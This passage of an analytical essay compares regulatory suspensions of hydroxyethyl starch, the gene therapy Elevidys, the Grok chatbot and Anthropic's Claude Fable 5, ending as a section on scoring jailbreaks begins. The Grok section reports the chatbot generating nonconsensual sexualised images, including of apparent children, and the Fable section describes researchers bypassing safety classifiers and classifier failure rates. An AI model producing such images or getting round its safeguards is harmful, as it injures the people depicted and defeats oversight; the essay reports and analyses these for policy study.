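The restrictions were a sensible compromise in principle, but they could work only if doctors followed them. The best evidence of harm came from intensive care, and the restrictions barred starch's use there while leaving it available for bleeding patients, in whom nobody had shown the same harm.

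### 2018: the safety committee overruled

Many doctors did not follow the restrictions on hydroxyethyl starch. Two studies that reached EMA in 2017, with data from 11 countries, found that about 9 per cent of starch patients were critically ill, 5 to 8 per cent had kidney impairment and 3 to 4 per cent had sepsis. Sweden asked for an urgent review that October. In January 2018 PRAC recommended a suspension for the second time, and a majority of national authorities agreed.

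The Commission was then supposed to make the decision binding. But some governments raised new questions at the committee stage, and in April the Commission asked PRAC to reconsider whether any patients would be left without a suitable treatment and whether further safeguards could work.

PRAC put the first question to the member states. All 26 that replied had alternatives available. Fifteen saw no unmet need, three were unsure and eight said starch filled a need. The eight said, among other things, that it restores blood volume quickly and can help patients who tolerate large volumes of fluid poorly. PRAC found little evidence that these advantages improved patient outcomes. Four countries also feared that a suspension would cause a surge in demand for albumin, a more expensive alternative, but PRAC noted that starch use had fallen sharply in 2012 and 2013 without any reported shortage.

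On the second question, PRAC considered and rejected warning labels, forms for doctors to sign, training, and deliveries restricted to approved hospitals. Some doctors were breaking the rules deliberately, often because national guidelines recommended wider use, so more information would not change their minds. A form would delay emergency treatment. And nobody could predict whether a bleeding patient who qualified for starch would develop sepsis soon afterwards.

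PRAC confirmed its recommendation in May, but 15 members dissented. They argued that nothing new had emerged about the risks since 2013, that doctors were following the limits on dose and duration, and that the trials showing harm had used different doses. They also warned that a suspension would endanger the new trials in surgery and trauma. Their argument about dose had some force, though nobody had shown that a small dose was safe in a septic patient.

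On 27 June the national authorities reversed their January vote and kept starch on the market. Twelve member states objected, as did Iceland and Norway. In EMA's *Divergent statement*, they estimated that tens of thousands of septic patients a year were still receiving starch. These patients were usually too ill to consent to the extra risk, and they could not expect to benefit, because starch made the deaths and kidney failure it was meant to prevent more likely.

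The Commission confirmed the new position on 17 July. The companies could supply only accredited hospitals whose staff had completed training. They also had to put warnings on the packaging and check again whether doctors followed the restrictions.

### 2022: suspension

The new study covered 1,863 prescriptions in 32 accredited hospitals in nine countries. According to EMA's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022), 23.9 per cent of these prescriptions broke the licence terms. In the earlier studies, the share was between 69 and 77.5 per cent.

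The share of prescriptions that broke the rules varied widely between countries. It was 5.7 per cent in Germany, 81.6 per cent in Italy, 85.0 per cent in the Netherlands and 94.1 per cent in Belgium. One Belgian hospital used starch outside its licence as part of a standard protocol, and another mostly gave it to women having caesarean sections. But the Dutch figure came from a single hospital and the Italian one from 38 prescriptions, so neither is a reliable guide to the whole country.

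Most of the doctors' violations involved using starch for an unapproved purpose, such as a caesarean, where the trials had not shown that it caused deaths. The more dangerous violations, giving it to patients in a banned group, made up 6.55 per cent of all prescriptions. Sepsis patients accounted for about 1 per cent.

The companies offered yearly tests for doctors. For the four countries with the worst results (the fourth was France), they also offered a database that would be used to cut off hospitals where violations reached 20 per cent. PRAC doubted that this was feasible, and objected that hospitals would enter the data only after treating the patient. It also expected that too few hospitals would take part in another study for it to show whether the measures worked. In February 2022 it recommended a suspension for the third time. Nine members dissented, noting how much compliance had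 improved. This time the national authorities agreed, again by a majority, and the Commission ordered the suspension on 24 May.

| | Safety committee | National authorities | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Suspend (June), then restrict (October) | Restrict | Restrict |
| 2018 | Suspend (January and May) | Suspend (January), then keep with controlled access (June) | Reconsider (April), then keep with controlled access (July) |
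| 2022 | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend, with optional delays |

Even then, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2022) let any country delay the suspension for up to 18 months on public health grounds. A country that did so had to enforce the 2018 safeguards, and the companies had to stop supplying any hospital they learned was ignoring those safeguards.

To have the suspension lifted, the companies must provide robust evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks in a relevant group of patients, along with measures that protect everyone else. This condition is harder to meet than Boeing's because it depends on changing the habits of doctors the companies don't employ, while Boeing could rewrite its own software.

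### Were the partial measures worth it?

Starch may have caused roughly 5,500 to 9,700 deaths among patients with sepsis in the four and a half years before controlled access. Between 2014 and 2017, 1.5 to 2 million people a year received it. The estimate assumes that 3 to 4 per cent of them, or 45,000 to 80,000 a year, had sepsis, that 30 per cent of such patients die without starch, and that starch raises this risk by 9 per cent, as in the pooled trials. The extra risk is then 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.027, or 27 deaths per 1,000 patients, which comes to about 1,200 to 2,200 deaths a year.

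The margin of error in the pooled trials alone means the true number could be anywhere from a fifth of that figure to almost twice it. If small doses do less harm, as the dissenters believed, the true number is lower than that figure. But even a fifth would be more than a thousand deaths, from a product whose benefits PRAC called modest and which most countries could easily replace.

Controlled access seems to have worked much better than the 2013 restrictions. Fresenius Kabi, by far the larger seller, estimated that about 679,000 patients received its starch in 2020. If 1 per cent of them (fewer than 7,000) had sepsis, the same method gives about 180 deaths a year. This estimate is uncertain, because the study found only 18 patients with sepsis and covered only hospitals that had agreed to take part. Still, error is unlikely to explain all of a fall this large.

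The measures are therefore easier to defend as proportionate in 2018 than in 2013. It was reasonable for regulators to try restrictions first, since the evidence of harm concerned particular groups of patients. Their mistake was to rely on warnings alone and wait almost four years to find out whether doctors were following them. Limiting supply to accredited hospitals in 2013 could probably have prevented most of the deaths in this estimate without a suspension. A suspension would have prevented nearly all of them, and there is little evidence that patients would have lost much.

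The trials that the 2018 dissenters wanted to wait for were still unfinished in February 2022, more than eight years after PRAC asked for them. A company whose product stays on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. A deadline, with automatic suspension if the companies missed it, would have given them a reason to finish the trials sooner.

### Elevidys: a request without an order

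In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the supply of Elevidys within a few days without issuing an order. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June the manufacturer, Sarepta, had stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. Then a third death became public, that of an adult in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry its gene into the body.

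On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, saying that it saw no new safety problem in patients who could still walk.

Two deaths were much stronger evidence against Elevidys than they would have been against starch. In rich countries, fewer than ten people in a million develop acute liver failure each year, so chance alone would produce fewer than 0.01 cases a year among 1,000 patients. The deaths were therefore enough to suspect the therapy without a randomised trial. The main disagreement was over which patients were in danger. Both Elevidys patients who died had been unable to walk, and older, heavier patients generally receive larger doses. The evidence was weaker for younger children who could walk.

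The FDA had stronger powers that it had not used. It can suspend the licence of a biological medicine immediately if it sees a danger to health, and it can order a recall if a product poses an imminent or substantial hazard. It would have had to justify either order, and Sarepta could have contested it. But the company also needed the agency's goodwill for its other therapies, and the FDA had just halted several of its trials. On 21 July Sarepta announced that it would pause shipments the following evening, saying it wanted to preserve its working relationship with the FDA. As Braithwaite's theory predicts, persuasion worked because the company could see that the regulator might take stronger action.

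The pause lasted six days. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments could resume for patients who could walk. It had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that the treatment had not caused it. In November 2025 the agency removed patients who could not walk from the licence, added its most prominent type of warning about liver failure and required a further safety study.

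The final licence covered roughly the patients whom Sarepta had wanted to keep supplying in July. The pause was still reasonable, because doctors can't reverse a gene therapy, whereas a week's delay rarely matters in a disease that progresses over years. The same approach would have achieved less with starch. Sarepta could stop the harm by halting its own shipments, but doctors would still have given starch to the wrong patients even if the manufacturers had agreed to every request about safe use.

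## Grok in January 2026: national blocks over sexualised images

Anyone could see the harm from Grok by opening the social network X, whereas researchers needed trials with thousands of patients to show that starch did harm. Grok is a chatbot from the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Elon Musk owns along with X. It has its own account on X and answers in public when users mention it. The Independent reports that X users got a feature on 29 December 2025 that altered photographs of real people. Many used it to undress women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three had ended their blocks by early February.

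### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in 11 days, and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to the total, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that probably showed children.

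The children's share of the sample is 101 / 20,000, or 0.00505, and its margin of error from sampling is

1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) = 0.00098

which is about 4,500 images out of 4.6 million. The range is therefore roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualised images, the same formula gives a margin of only about 30,000 on 3 million.

Sorting mistakes could matter far more. If the software wrongly put 3 in every 1,000 images into the children's category and nobody corrected it, about 60 of the 101 would be errors. The definition of "sexualised" also makes a large difference. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women in a deliberately conservative estimate of 41 per cent of posts, or 1.8 million. In a smaller study published on 5 January, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the research group AI Forensics found that 53 per cent of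 some 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. The total was evidently in the millions, but the estimates differ by more than a million.

None of the estimates measures how many of the people depicted had consented. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' instructions, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The estimates also leave out the standalone Grok app, whose images outsiders can't sample. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse material, that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

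### Three blocks

Indonesia's communication ministry issued a public warning on 7 January. ANTARA, the state news agency, reports that the ministry's initial investigation found no specific safeguards in Grok against making pornography from photographs of Indonesians, and that the ministry threatened to block Grok and X. Three days later, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. The legal basis was a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to carry or facilitate prohibited content (Ashri, 2026, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*). The minister did not specify which of Grok's services the block covered or how long it would last. Two days after the block was announced, journalists at the newspaper Kompas could still use Grok on the chatbot's own website and on X.

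Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards, and received replies on 7 and 9 January. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) quotes the regulator's objection that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address risks in the tool's design. On 11 January the regulator blocked Grok as an interim precaution while its legal process continued.

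Musk responded publicly that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Starch manufacturers could have made a similar argument about doctors who ignored the licence. Musk also called the blocks censorship and said rival products could put people in bikinis too. He was partly right about the rivals. When Kompas tried a similar request, Google's Gemini complied, but ChatGPT raised concerns about sexualised clothing and the person's age.

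The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January. The responsible minister said that the AI was being used for child pornography and that the government could not delay, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. Mitra (2026) reports in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* that the country's telecommunications commission blocked the app within 24 hours of the request.

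| Country | Warning | Blocked | Lifted | What the government relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 7 January | 10 January | 1 February | Written plan from X; the ministry would check it and could block Grok again |
| Malaysia | 3 and 8 January | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place; continued monitoring |
| Philippines | None known | 16 January | 21 January | Promise to remove image manipulation; a technical assessment; continued monitoring |

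All three governments had blocked Grok before CCDH published its estimate of the total on 22 January. A few examples were enough to prove that Grok would make illegal images, and CCDH's sampling later showed how large the problem was.

### Whether the fixes worked

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. But researchers at Indonesia's parliament pointed out that everyone else could still reach similar tools through an "Edit image" button or the standalone app (DPR RI, 2026).

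The more important change came on 14 January, when xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, including paying ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app was still undressing real people in images after that. Reuters testers also found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

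The governments should have tested the fixes before they lifted the blocks. Malaysia relied on what its regulator described as explanations and "initial confirmation" from the company, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia accepted a plan and promised to verify it later, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Only the Philippines is known to have made a technical assessment first. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) mentions the assessment but does not give its results.

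A regulator could have tested the filter in a day or two by making 300 attempts with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. If a filter fails once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of revealing at least one failure.

Indonesia and Malaysia kept the option of blocking Grok again, as the CITES committee kept the option of suspending Mexico again when it lifted its suspension in exchange for a plan. The threat to block Grok is more credible because a government can block a website within a day, without another country's vote.

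### Regulators that left Grok available

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom could not block the service itself. It would have had to ask a court for an order, which it called a significant intervention because it also cuts people off from lawful services and information (Ofcom, 2026).

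The investigation is still open. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X reply before making a final one.

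Ofcom also found that the law let it investigate Grok's activity on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone app. It still persuaded the company to restrict that app. Ofcom reported in October that Grok now blocked users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with its image tools.

In the United States, xAI's home country, California's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists both steps, along with a police raid on X's offices in Paris and a five-day ultimatum from Brazil's chief prosecutor.

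The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised". It is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features, as the law requires for new features that have a critical impact on a platform's risks.

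X's own reports give the Commission considerable evidence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three yearly risk reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include each version of Grok because each is either part of X or closely enough related to it, though X may answer that Grok is a separate service.

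The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* explains that the Commission could order interim measures if it thought X had not made meaningful changes. The restrictions of 14 January made such an order harder to justify, though the later test results would have been a reason to reconsider. The investigation still had no outcome by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

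A decision against X would probably face a court challenge and opposition from the US government. The Commission had already fined X 120 million euros in a separate case, and X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

### Why this harm was easy to prove

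The Grok images only partly fit the definition of diffuse harm. The harm to each victim was not small, because a single image can do serious damage to the person in it. But the victims lived in many countries, and each had little power to act. A woman may never learn that a stranger has used Grok to undress her in a photograph. If she does, she can report that post, but she can't make xAI change the product.

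Given the volume of images, Malaysia was right to reject a remedy based on user reports. Three million images in 11 days is about 273,000 a day. If a moderator needed 30 seconds for each, X would have needed nearly 300 people working eight-hour shifts to review them all. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The harm was easy to detect and attribute because Grok's account published the images under its own name. Diffuse harm is usually hard to detect and attribute. The images were also harmful in themselves and would not have existed without Grok, whereas many of the starch patients who died would have died anyway.

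Gradual effects on people's beliefs or mental health have none of these advantages. Suppose a chatbot used by ten million people raises the share who become depressed in a year from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent, which is 10,000 extra cases. A randomised trial would need about 750,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas CCDH needed only 20,000 images. Reading the conversations might not help, because each could look harmless and a user's depression could have other causes, such as losing a job or a partner.

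The Commission's case against TikTok gives an idea of how long this takes. Taştan Sevinç (2026) reports in *EU preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of digital rules over minors’ safety* that the proceedings began in February 2024. The Commission did not reach a preliminary finding on the "rabbit hole effect" until 5 November 2026. In this effect, TikTok's feed recommends more and more videos about a topic such as sadness or weight loss to someone who keeps watching them. TikTok disputes the finding.

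Even then, the Commission did not have to identify anyone the videos had made ill. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), it concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk. CITES also avoids the need to prove harm, by asking exporters to show that their trade is harmless. A duty to assess risks is probably the only practical basis for acting against gradual harm from chatbots, although a company can formally meet that duty with a poor assessment.

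Evidence from visible images also depends on researchers having access to them. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform. CCDH could not have drawn its sample if Grok had sent every image privately.

### Would coordination have helped?

Just Security argues that nobody effectively stopped Grok, and that nobody could have without international coordination. It proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. The opposing view is that a few determined governments were enough, since xAI restricted the product for all users four days after the first block.

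The dates give this second view only limited support. X introduced its first restriction on 9 January, before any block. Ofcom's deadline and X's second reply to Malaysia fell on the same day. By 14 January, Ofcom had opened its investigation and the senators had written to Apple and Google. Removal from the app stores would probably have hurt X more than losing access to Malaysia. The blocks added to the pressure, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

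The blocks also did little to protect people in the countries that imposed them. A block in Malaysia stops Malaysians from using Grok, but a user in Canada can still use it to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph and post the result on X. By contrast, a country that closed its airspace to the 737 MAX protected everyone there from a crash of that plane. A national block on an image tool works mainly by pushing the company to change the product everywhere.

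xAI did so only in part. Besides the general limits on editing, it disabled some functions only where they were illegal, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the later restrictions on pornography applied only to British users. Just Security is right that this gives people in countries with weak laws less protection.

Faster data exchange would have made little difference, though, because the images were public and Malaysia sent its first notice five days after the feature appeared. The harmful delay was the six days between that notice and X's first restriction. At the average rate, Grok made about 1.6 million sexualised images in that time.

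Governments could have saved some of that time by acting at once. Grok was almost certainly producing illegal images, and users would have lost little if one feature had been switched off, so the case for an interim measure was far stronger than in the Tern example. But only the company could switch off just that feature. A government had to block the whole chatbot, which took more away from users but was still defensible for a few days.

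Coordination would have been most useful when the three governments were deciding whether to restore access. If they had agreed on one test and kept Grok blocked until it passed in all three countries, xAI could not have satisfied each government separately with promises. The governments could also have published the results for regulators with fewer staff. This would have required a shared laboratory and a few calls between the governments, but no new treaty.

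### From suspension to prohibition

The EU has since banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament proposed the ban in March 2026 as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May. The package took effect on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

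The ban has three parts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The first two bar companies from selling a system in the EU if its purpose is to create such images or if it lacks reasonable safety measures against creating them. The third applies to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system in their work.

A prohibition makes more sense than a suspension for apps built to undress people, because the product itself is the problem and the company has nothing to fix. The ban covers every supplier, which partly answers Musk's complaint that governments had singled out Grok. Authorities also no longer have to wait for images to spread before they act.

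General chatbots such as Grok fall under the second part, where the authority still has to judge individual products. If users make a million attempts a day to undress someone and a filter stops 99 per cent of them, the chatbot still produces 10,000 images. The authority must test the filter, hear the company's objections, decide whether the filter is reasonable and say what would make it acceptable. The ban makes a breach easier to prove, since the authority can point to missing safeguards, but much of the procedure will resemble that of a suspension.

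Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule before it had finished enforcing the existing one. The slow investigation of X gives that criticism some weight. But the Digital Services Act's risk duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, so a small company can sell a nudification app without being subject to them. Ofcom's trouble with the standalone Grok app came from a similar gap.

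The Commission is using the two laws together. As the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta under the Digital Services Act how they protect users from these tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The requests do not imply that the companies broke the law. Many small developers may be beyond the reach of European authorities, but they still depend on app stores, search results and advertisements to find customers.

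## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by that night it had taken both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. The order had worldwide effect because Anthropic is an American company that can switch off its own models, whereas Malaysia's block on Grok left the chatbot running in other countries.

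Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying system with different safeguards. The system is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software before hackers find the flaws. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards.

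### From release to restoration

The US government knew about Fable 5 before the public did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a similar source, who made the weaker claim that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected.

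| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5.21 p.m.; users lose access by about 10 p.m. |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
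| 23 June | Legion, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the warning reached the government when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon had already told Anthropic. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

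Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Anthropic could not have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice it would have had to withdraw the models even if the government had offered to accept a fix.

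### An export licence as an off switch

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

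The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It applied to every destination and every foreign person "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule against foreigners from every country.

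Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving it to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, counts as exporting it to Canada. Anthropic therefore could not comply simply by blocking foreign internet addresses. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, adds that users don't state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location.

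Whether the department had the power to issue the order depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Fable. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights are the clearest case of technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. The government has a stronger argument that the answers are exports, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Fable wrote a working cyberweapon for a foreign user, that answer might well be an export. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and the order also blocked harmless uses, such as a French teacher planning a lesson.

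To ban all access, the department had to treat remote use as an export. Its bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

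The best counter-argument is distillation, in which a developer copies part of what a model can do by training its own model on enough of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code. The article argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

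The objections to the order are strong, though Rozenshtein considered the government's authority at least plausible and no court ever ruled on it. The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because it formally left every American with access, and an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

### A disputed finding

David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working cyberweapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.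 A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

In his letter, Lutnick also mentioned the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters and Bloomberg saw the letter, and Bloomberg noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

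Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass. On the night of the order, it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which had revealed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. The company acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses like this one, and argued that requiring developers to withdraw any model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

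Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could reproduce the demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so Chinese intelligence would not have needed Fable for this.

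Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon demonstrated, although it ran the tests itself and had a great deal to lose. Its claim is easy to check, and some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and found the government's response far out of proportion to its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

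However, officials may have worried less about the demonstration itself than that a more patient attacker might unlock much more dangerous abilities. Amazon's team had got past the safeguards within days of the release, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The two sides also applied different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which judges a model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, from a capability-based approach, which restricts any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's tests are a strong defence under the incremental-risk approach but almost irrelevant under the capability-based one. Hoefer points out that the government has not published a standard for which findings lead to which restrictions, so Anthropic could not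 have known which approach it had to satisfy.

The order more likely covered Mythos 5 because of which organisations had access. The bypass also doesn't explain its inclusion, since Mythos 5 users had far fewer safeguards to get past. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

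### The case for speed

Nobody can take back an attack tool once someone has copied it, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. As in the Tern example, even a small chance of irreversible harm can justify a stop. The order also caused fairly little disruption at first, because Fable was three days old, few users had probably come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

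However, the government should count only the harm that Fable added beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. It could have checked Anthropic's comparison in a few days by giving the same tasks to several public models. A weekend suspension is therefore easy to defend, but 18 days of controls need a better justification, such as evidence that the bypass led to something other models could not do.

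Officials could also have issued a narrower order. Fable already passed certain sensitive requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so they could have told Anthropic to send every security-related request to that model until the tests were finished and leave Fable available for everything else. Unlike the governments that blocked Grok, the US government could give its order directly to the developer.

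### The terms of reinstatement

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But if 1 attempt in 100 gets through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred attempts would also be conspicuous, and the company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

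The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic hasn't published the rate, but even a low one can block far more harmless requests than real attempts. Suppose programmers send Fable 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them use the forbidden technique. If the classifier catches 99 per cent of those but also blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it stops 990 real attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests.

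Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which makes false alarms less annoying. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the fix made little difference to what an attacker could learn from the reported technique. Its main value may have been to show the government that Anthropic could close a gap quickly.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is better evidence than Malaysia relied on when it restored Grok, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

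Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to the model's safeguards, with help from its staff. The company will report serious jailbreaks to the government, share the new safeguards it builds in response and supply computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Lutnick could reimpose the controls with another letter if the company broke its promises.

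### Scoring a jailbreak

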